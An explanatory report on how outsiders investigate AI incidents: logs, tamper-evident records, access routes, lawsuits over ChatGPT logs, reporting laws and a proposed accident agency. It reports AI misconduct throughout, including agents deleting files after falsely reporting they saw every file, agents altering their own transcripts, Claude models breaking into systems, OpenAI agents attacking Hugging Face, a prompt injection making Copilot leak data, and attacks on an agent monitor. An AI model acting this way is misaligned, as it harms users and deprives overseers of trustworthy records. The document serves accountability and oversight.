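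An incident investigator already knows of one input that led to a failure, so the number of untested inputs matters less. The bigger problem is that the investigator cannot separate the model from the software around it, since that software caused the Claude Code problems of 2026.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the answers come from the actual system. Casper and colleagues argue that such access is insufficient, which is compatible with its being the minimum. After an incident, the system's answers are good evidence only while the public interface still connects to the version that failed.

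In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the causes of incidents into three groups. *System factors* include training, the system prompt and the software around the model. *Contextual factors* are the task, the tools and the information the agent comes across. *Cognitive errors* are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system, access to the system, and details of the agent's tools.

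Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw through which a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Public reports described the attack but did not show whether Copilot had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for the user's, or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

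Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the exact version of the system and a redacted log, and that companies keep the complete log for investigators. But companies may not keep such logs for long. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage altogether.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it and time to study it, because a company may provide one without the others. A European code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

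Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest takes a few weeks, costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and would not detect deliberate concealment. The highest should detect it, but they consider that level infeasible today. METR's investigation of OpenAI does not fit any of the four, because METR had nearly complete transcripts but could not run the main model.

The frameworks define "grey-box" access differently. For Casper and Charnock and their colleagues, it includes a partial view inside the model, such as the probability of each token. For Dehghantanha and Homayoun, it means the logs, prompts and tool records of a business that uses someone else's model, with no view inside the model. A company could promise an investigator grey-box access and then hand over token probabilities but no transcript, and the probabilities alone would be almost useless for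 reconstructing a deletion. An agreement that lists the records the company must provide avoids this problem.

They also disagree about what makes evidence strong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that confidence increases with depth of access. Their hypothetical example is a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider has the weights and training data, so it can trace the cause with high confidence. The firm using the assistant reaches medium confidence from its logs, and an outside regulator reaches only low confidence.

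In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) place more emphasis on who wrote the record. They made one careful alteration to each of 115 records of agents' work and asked AI models and people to distinguish them from clean records. The model that did this best flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the clean ones. The human panel flagged 37 percent and 10 percent. The researchers then compared a new set of records with a log kept outside the agent's software. This check caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

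Deeper access to a model is more useful for explaining why it acted, as in the financial example, where the cause lay in the training data. An independent log is more useful than the weights for establishing what the model did, particularly when the party with the deepest access is also trying to avoid blame.

### A customer's deleted files

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 working files. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the developer had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. But 614 folders in the test area were pointers to the originals, and Claude followed them while cleaning up. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Claude admitted the mistake at once, but many Reddit users blamed the developer for not taking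 basic precautions.

Fault is harder to settle when the maker blames the customer. In an invented example, an accounting firm uses an online agent to manage its files. On 3 March an employee asks it to "remove the duplicate invoices from the 2025 folder". The folder holds 12,400 files, of which only 900 are duplicates, and the agent deletes all 12,400. The maker says that the agent followed the customer's instructions and that the employee clicked "Confirm".

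An outsider would first have to turn this statement into something testable. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, says that a claim must specify the policy that applies, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for deciding whether the claim is true. The maker claims both that every file the agent deleted on 3 March was a duplicate invoice and that the wording of the request caused any loss.

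**Public interface and the customer's own records.** The company that stores the firm's files logged 12,400 deletions made with the agent's key, and a backup shows that 11,500 of those files were not duplicates. This disproves the first claim, provided that nobody else was using the key. One confirmed exception would have been enough to disprove it, but the maker would need a complete record of the deletions to prove it true. The outsider also gives today's agent the same task 300 times on a copy of the folder, and it never deletes the whole folder. Its failure rate is now probably below 1 percent, but the maker may have changed the agent since March.

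**Full transcript.** The agent's file-listing tool had returned only the first 900 names, all of them duplicates, with a note that the list was incomplete. The agent wrote that the folder contained only duplicates and deleted it. The employee had clicked a box labeled "Finish cleaning up 2025 invoices?" Zhao distinguishes a click like this, logged by the agent's own interface, from an independently recorded approval that names the exact action. The click shows that someone using the employee's account agreed to something, but not that they agreed to delete the folder. But the maker's software produced the transcript, and the storage log can confirm only the deletions. A screenshot would help confirm the box's wording.

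**System prompt and tool configuration.** The maker had told the agent to complete clean-up tasks without asking questions, and had given it a tool that could permanently delete a whole folder. These choices do not rule out the maker's explanation, because a customer can still give a bad instruction. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that an agent may faithfully carry out dangerous instructions from a trusted user. The outsider therefore has to test the wording of the customer's instruction.

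**Fixed snapshot.** The maker restores the March version with its original prompt and tools. The outsider runs it 1,000 times under each of four conditions:

| Condition | Runs in which the agent deleted the whole folder |
|---|---|
| As on 3 March | 80 |
| Clearer request: "delete only exact copies and keep one of each" | 76 |
| Complete list of files | 4 |
| No instruction to avoid further questions | 50 |

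The clearer request prevented only four deletions. Allowing for chance, better wording might prevent up to about 28 deletions per 1,000 runs, or roughly a third of the failures, so the customer's wording was not the main cause. A complete list prevented 76 deletions, and removing the maker's instruction prevented 30. These add up to more than the 80 failures because some failures depended on both causes.

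The outsider can use the same runs to test the proposed fix. If the maker only publishes advice on writing clearer requests, most of the failures will continue. Returning complete lists should work much better, though the outsider would also need to try it on folders too large for the model to read in full.

In interviews, engineers could say whether they had known the lists were incomplete. Their answers would help determine how much blame the maker deserves, but not what caused the deletion. They would be more convincing if an earlier complaint or a dated bug report supported them.

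**Activations and weights** might show whether the model had registered that the list was incomplete when it wrote that it had seen everything, and so whether it disregarded the warning or overlooked it. The customer's case does not depend on which it was.

**Training data.** The maker may have rewarded the model for finishing clean-up tasks quickly. An outsider with access to the training data could find such examples, but to show that they affected the model's behavior, the outsider would need a version retrained without them, which normally only the maker can produce.

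The outsider disproved the first claim without help from the maker, and undermined the second with a snapshot and its configuration. Neither result required the weights. The same method could have cleared the maker. If the employee's saved message had been "delete the 2025 folder", the storage log would have shown that the agent did what the customer asked.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Companies have reasonable objections to deep access. Someone who can read activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, and Charnock and colleagues note that even token probabilities can reveal details of its design. An investigator who works with several companies could carry trade secrets between them. Logs contain users' private messages, and readers of a published transcript might learn how to make a weapon or get past a safety filter.

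Casper and colleagues reply that developers already accept a similar risk with their own staff, who may pose a greater threat to trade secrets because competitors regularly try to recruit them. This is a fair answer about trade secrets, but it does not address the risk to users whose messages are in the logs.

Investigators can examine the weights or logs in a secure room at the developer's premises and leave without copies. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. The arrangement protects the weights well, but the developer controls the building, the computers and the timetable. Nobody else can repeat the analysis, and an investigator who thinks of a new question after leaving needs another invitation, as METR did twice.

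A company can redact private or dangerous passages and mark where each one was, how long it was and why it was removed. Readers can then see how much is missing, but they have to trust the company, or an investigator such as METR that has read the original, about whether the missing text matters.

Cryptography can at least show that nobody altered the rest of a redacted record. The company could replace each removed passage with a digital fingerprint of the original, and a court that later obtained the passage could check it against the fingerprint. Once the company permanently erases the passage, though, the fingerprint proves only that something was there. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agents' work, addresses a related conflict between a person's right to have data erased and the need to keep a record unchanged.

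A company may also refuse access altogether. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference if it does so without adequate justification. That is sensible when rating a company's openness. In a dispute over a particular incident, however, a refusal leaves the company's claim unsupported but does not show that it is false.

The outsider can write a test for the company to run on the real model or logs, and the company returns only the result. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors first develop their tests on a mock model. The company could still see the test in advance or run it on a different model.

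Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, ran secret safety questions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and tried to keep the model's weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. They used a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software running inside, which each side checks before sending in its own material. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends the same kind of hardware to protect weights from theft.

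The trial still required trust in Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer do not conspire against them, but Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Its services also signed and verified the proof of what was running, and the evaluators could not inspect all of its code. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the human work of legal agreements and code review, not computing power.

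Enclaves are better suited to running a fixed set of questions than to investigating incidents. Both sides have to approve the code before it runs, so the company can veto each new line of inquiry. Investigators can also miss what they did not think to ask about. METR discovered only on its third visit that agents had altered their own transcripts, and a query written before the first visit probably would not have looked for this.

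An enclave set up after an incident proves only which model is running now. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for *model version attestation*, a dated proof, created when the model produces an output, of which model and settings produced it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that already provides part of this by letting anyone verify which versions of the model, its software and its system prompt are approved to run.

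In the simplest tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. The log's owner could still rebuild the chain undetected unless someone else had kept a copy of an earlier fingerprint. Larger logs combine the fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until only one is left. With 80 million entries this takes 27 rounds, so checking one entry requires only a few fingerprints. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design whose proof for a log of that size is 3 kilobytes.

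These methods show that nobody has changed the log since it was written, but not that it was true or complete when written. Dai and colleagues made an agent's software leave out a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. All 28 false records passed the fingerprint chain's check. They also examined 16 widely available systems for running agents, and in every one, only the agent's own software wrote the record. One of these systems, SWE-agent, had dropped some of the model's replies in 19 of 28 runs, though nobody had tampered with it.

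A second log kept elsewhere, like the storage company's in the example of the accounting firm, would catch most such gaps. But whoever keeps it also holds a second copy of the customer's private data. Zhao proposes recording only the details needed to check a particular claim, such as the recipient of an email and a fingerprint of its attachment. This protects privacy, but the log might not contain what investigators need to answer a question that nobody anticipated before the incident.

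## How outsiders obtain access, and on whose terms

Even a complete, tamper-evident log is useful to outsiders only if they can get a copy. Outsiders can obtain evidence about an AI incident by testing the public product, accepting an invitation from the company, seeking a court order, or relying on a law that requires the company to report or preserve information.

| Route | Who can use it | Who sets the scope | Who can redact | How soon it works |
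|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Anyone with an account | The outsider, within the terms of service | Nobody, but the company decides what the product displays | The same day |
| Invitation | Researchers the company selects | The company and the researchers, by agreement | Usually the company | Weeks or months |
| Court order | People with a legal claim, and governments | A judge | A judge, at either side's request | Months or years |
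| Incident-reporting law | Mostly officials | Lawmakers and the agency they appoint | The agency, or the company in what it publishes | Days, for a first report to officials |

### Testing a public product

Anyone with an account can ask an AI model their own questions and publish the answers without permission from the company that runs it. Simon Willison needed only a paid account to investigate Grok 4's searches. But users have to accept the company's terms of service, which typically forbid them to bypass safety measures or extract details of the model. An investigator who wants to reproduce a dangerous answer has to send much the same request as the original user, and the company may close both accounts.

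In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would not take legal action against researchers who test its models in good faith and follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would not close these researchers' accounts. Researchers need both, because a company that has ruled out legal action can still cut off their access halfway through a test.

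According to Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves at the time. This matters especially to anyone disputing an official account, because the company would be judging the good faith of its own critic.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI models, based on the one for software security. Researchers would file standard reports that identify the system and explain how to reproduce the flaw. Companies would accept reports of other flaws as well as security bugs. A shared centre would pass the reports to other developers, because a request that gets past one model's safeguards often gets past another's.

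Companies have mostly adopted narrower programmes. Anthropic began paying invited researchers in 2024 to find ways round its safeguards. OpenAI did the same for its biology safeguards in 2025, but participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement, so the programme does not help them challenge the company in public. Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office to exempt this kind of testing from the law against bypassing digital locks. The office declined in October 2024, so researchers still depend largely on each company's goodwill.

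Even an ideal safe harbour would protect only tests of the current product. It would not give investigators access to withdrawn snapshots or other people's transcripts.

### Invited investigators

A company can give invited investigators almost anything, including evidence that no court or regulator has thought to request. On 9 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with its investigators.

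These terms avoid the tight limits on time and dates in METR's earlier investigation at OpenAI. With a longer period to search, METR can look for signs that the models had reasoned in the same biased way before, when they could not reach a real company. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but both must agree to any extension. Anthropic's summary of the agreement covers time and access, but not who can redact the findings.

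No findings had been published by 4 November, eight weeks after the announcement, but this is not a sign of obstruction. METR had warned in July that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and The Decoder reports that METR suggested narrower initial inquiries to give the public the basic facts sooner.

### Can a guest contradict the host?

Critics of the OpenAI investigation argued that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill cannot be independent of it. METR's record is some evidence against the strongest version of this argument. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026). It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but said that several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Part of its confidence came from publicly visible evidence rather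 than Anthropic's argument, since it said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

That May, METR reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk from AI that automates research. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, so readers might have seen only a mild review of the improved text, without the original criticism. METR (2026) therefore published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. Other companies and reviewers could easily do the same.

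METR has also published criticism of OpenAI. *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, includes an October 2026 report on how two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

This shows that an invited reviewer can criticise its host and be invited back. But METR accepted the main conclusion of Anthropic's sabotage report, and rejecting a company's main conclusion about safety would be a harder test of whether a reviewer is invited back. The published reviews are also a biased sample, because they include only reviews that companies agreed to commission.

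Companies' power over redaction is another problem. METR's first *Frontier Risk Report* drew on tests of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no editorial control over the report, but they approved which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose. If a company withholds the evidence for a criticism, the criticism can look like mere opinion.

METR depends on the companies it examines for access, but it does not need fees from them. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents.

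### Chatbot logs in court

A court can force a company to produce records it has refused to share, but only for someone with a legal claim. Several families are suing OpenAI over deaths they say ChatGPT helped cause. How much each family knew at the start depended partly on whose ChatGPT account was involved.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, a Connecticut woman named Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate had no account it could open to read his ChatGPT conversations, but he had made some of them public. They show the chatbot agreeing with his belief that his mother was spying on him, but they contain no specific discussion of killing her or himself. According to Fortune (2025), the lawsuit says OpenAI declined to give the estate the full history. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether the missing conversations would help the estate's case or OpenAI's.

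The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. Their lawsuit accuses the chatbot of coaching him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company said the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he began using it.

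Both sides can be accurate about the parts they cite. A count of more than 100 referrals is little evidence of what ChatGPT wrote in its other answers, and a harmful answer does not establish that Raine would otherwise have lived. The complete log could settle what ChatGPT told him, but the dispute about causation would remain, as it did after Michael Barr's study of Toyota's software.

The fullest ruling on access so far comes from a case in Canada. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and the shooter had opened another. Survivors, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California for negligence.

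The plaintiffs already had the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations, and the dispute was over whether the public could read them. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court to keep all the logs secret, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation, and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts companies from disclosing their users' messages.

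On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments. The police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. In the month or more since the motions were filed, nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT. She also called sealing everything "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published much of the material.

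Corley ordered OpenAI to release the logs on 8 December, except for conversations about making explosives and other weapons, which the plaintiffs had asked to exclude. The plaintiffs also wanted to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, but Corley refused because ChatGPT's replies to someone who claimed to be a troubled minor were a central issue in the case. A company that chose its own redactions might have removed those replies.

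The ruling does not bind other courts, and it found only that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies, not that it never could. The ruling will still help outsiders who want to check press reports based on unnamed sources. But the logs contain only what the shooter and ChatGPT wrote. To judge whether OpenAI was negligent, the court will also need internal records of what the company's staff knew when they closed the first account.

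The release comes almost ten months after the shooting, which is quick for litigation. The inquiry by the province's privacy commissioner has not been faster. The commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company asked a court in October to review the order.

### Large samples and missing logs

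Newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright have obtained far more data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang twice ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this endangered users' privacy, but Wang answered that removing those details and limiting who could see the logs by court order protected that privacy well enough.

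Outsiders could use such a sample to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, which they could never do from one victim's log. If the conversations were a random sample and a reliable search found no example of a particular harmful answer, that answer's rate would probably be below about 3 in 20 million. But the protective order that made the disclosure acceptable normally prevents the newspapers' experts from using the logs for anything outside the case.

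A court order also gives outsiders only what the search that follows it finds. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the newspapers asked the judge to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted conversation logs and had concealed for two years that it could search its data for their articles. These allegations are hard to test because chatbot users have no equivalent of the car computer that held the missing data in the Key Largo case.

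Eight US states joined the litigation against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, filing separate suits with the same lawyers and many identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). States can afford a longer fight over documents than most families can, but they also choose which documents to publish. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that it is still unsettled whether the company can be held legally responsible for the deaths.

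### What incident-reporting laws require

New laws in Europe and the United States require AI companies to report some incidents without waiting for a lawsuit:

| Law | What a company must report | To whom, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | For high-risk systems, national authorities, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; for the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's AI Office, "without undue delay" |
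| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the most powerful models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; another authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving the most powerful models | The state, within 72 hours; in force from January 2027 |

The incident reports required by these laws go mainly to officials. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. EU authorities must keep companies' trade secrets and source code confidential. So even if a company reports an incident on time, the victim may be unable to read the report.

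Some provisions would still help a later reconstruction. The EU Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell the authorities before altering it in a way that might affect later study of an incident's causes. Providers must also keep these systems' automatic logs for at least six months. However, general chatbots mostly fall outside the high-risk category, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, which had been due in August 2026. In California, a company that redacts its published safety documents must describe and justify the redactions, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

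The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, but it might qualify under a different clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first and decides whether officials hear about the incident.

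The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may do more for victims than any of these. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who presents a plausible claim for compensation can ask a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The subpostmasters in the Horizon cases faced the opposite presumption, that the computer had worked properly.

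### Proposals in Washington

The United States has no comparable federal law. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that OpenAI did not have to publish as much as it did about the Hugging Face attack, and that it gave the outside researchers access voluntarily.

Two members of Congress have asked for more. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records. Rep. Greg Casar's office called for public hearings and a full investigation in a letter to OpenAI. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and a confidentiality agreement with a company would not normally excuse a witness from obeying one. But legislators choose cases for political as well as technical reasons, and few of their staff could analyse a thousand transcripts.

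Several bills would create permanent powers. One proposed soon after the attack would let federal authorities halt AI models, and another would require security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to a news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, describes three more recent proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. None had become law by 4 December.

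One of the three, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, defines incidents more broadly than California does. A published version has four triggers for a critical safety incident, and three of them, including loss of control of a model, require no harm. The act would also have Congress's auditors report every year on whether AI auditing firms had remained independent of the companies they audit. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

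The White House has so far relied on voluntary promises. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under an accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired this way resembles an invited investigator more than an official one, since the company selects and pays it. The auditor might check that a company keeps good logs, which would help after an incident, but the accord gives the public no right to see them.

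Another proposal is a national database of AI incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, wants companies to report failures there so that others can learn from them. A database could show that several companies had suffered the same kind of failure, but someone would still have to test each company's own explanation.

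### The case for an AI accident investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, write that no government agency has both the duty and the expertise to investigate an incident like the Hugging Face attack. As far as they know, everyone who examined the attack did so with OpenAI's consent. They want Congress to create a body for AI similar to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. They published their argument in the Guardian in September 2026, and Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises it.

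The proposed agency could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, it would investigate an incident only if it met clear conditions, and could not look beyond that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that a company did not face several inquiries at once.

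An agency with these powers could have resolved much of what METR left open at OpenAI. It could have demanded the transcripts from May and June and required the company to restore the model it had locked away. It would also have answered to the public for its choice of questions. But a rule that limited it too narrowly to the incident might have excluded those early transcripts, so the law would need to let investigators trace causes that predate the incident.

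Under its *party system*, the NTSB lets the manufacturers and operators it investigates take part in the fact-finding because their engineers understand the machine. They work under the board's direction, and the board excludes lawyers and insurers. Parties can propose findings, but the board alone determines the probable cause. It can also expel a party, as it did with Tesla in 2018 after the company published its own claims about a fatal crash during the investigation.

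The Lauda Air investigation relied on Boeing for its simulator, which shows both the value and the danger of involving the manufacturer. In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a review of the NTSB, the research institute RAND warned that parties to an investigation have a conflict of interest when they face lawsuits, and that the board needed more expertise of its own. Victims' families cannot be parties, so nobody with an interest in blaming the manufacturer is present to balance it.

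AI makes this dependence worse. Boeing's engineers could explain how a thrust reverser worked, but Anthropic's staff needed weeks of experiments to form a view of why Mythos 5 had published malware. An agency would need its own people who could design such experiments, and the companies it investigated would be competing to hire them.

### The case against

This kind of inquiry can be useful for AI, although a common objection is that AI changes too quickly for it. The NTSB published its preliminary report on the Uber crash in Tempe after about two months and its final report after 20 months. An AI company may replace its model several times in 20 months, so the final recommendations could concern a product that no longer exists. Publishing a preliminary report partly addresses this problem. Preserving a snapshot of the model on the first day helps more, because investigators can then take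 their time without losing the evidence. Late findings can also be useful if the cause outlasts the model, as a training method might.

Secrecy is a harder problem. An agency with logs and model weights from several competing companies would be an obvious target for spies and thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. The agency could reduce the risk by working only on the companies' premises, but fewer people would then be able to check its findings. Strong legal protection for trade secrets would have the same drawback. If the agency could publish only its conclusions, outsiders would have to trust it as they now have to trust the companies.

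The most serious objection is that companies might stop looking for incidents, or stop admitting to them. Anthropic found its four incidents by voluntarily searching its own records. If each discovery led to a federal investigation and a lawsuit, a company might search less thoroughly or keep fewer transcripts.

Aviation has reduced this problem by separating safety findings from punishment. US law bars the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident from lawsuits for damages, although courts can use its investigators' factual reports. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and those who do often avoid a penalty. An agency that investigates AI incidents could offer companies similar protection for incidents they report promptly. This would put some of the burden on victims, who could not rely on the agency's explanation in court and might have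 to commission their own.

Voluntary disclosure is also less dependable than the objection assumes. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, includes the argument that the public knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because OpenAI's agents happened to attack another company. That may be too strong, since OpenAI might have published something anyway, but Hugging Face, the company attacked, announced it first. When an AI agent damages only its developer's own systems, no outside victim can announce it. A duty to report would then work only if the developer expected an auditor or a whistleblower to reveal what it had left out.
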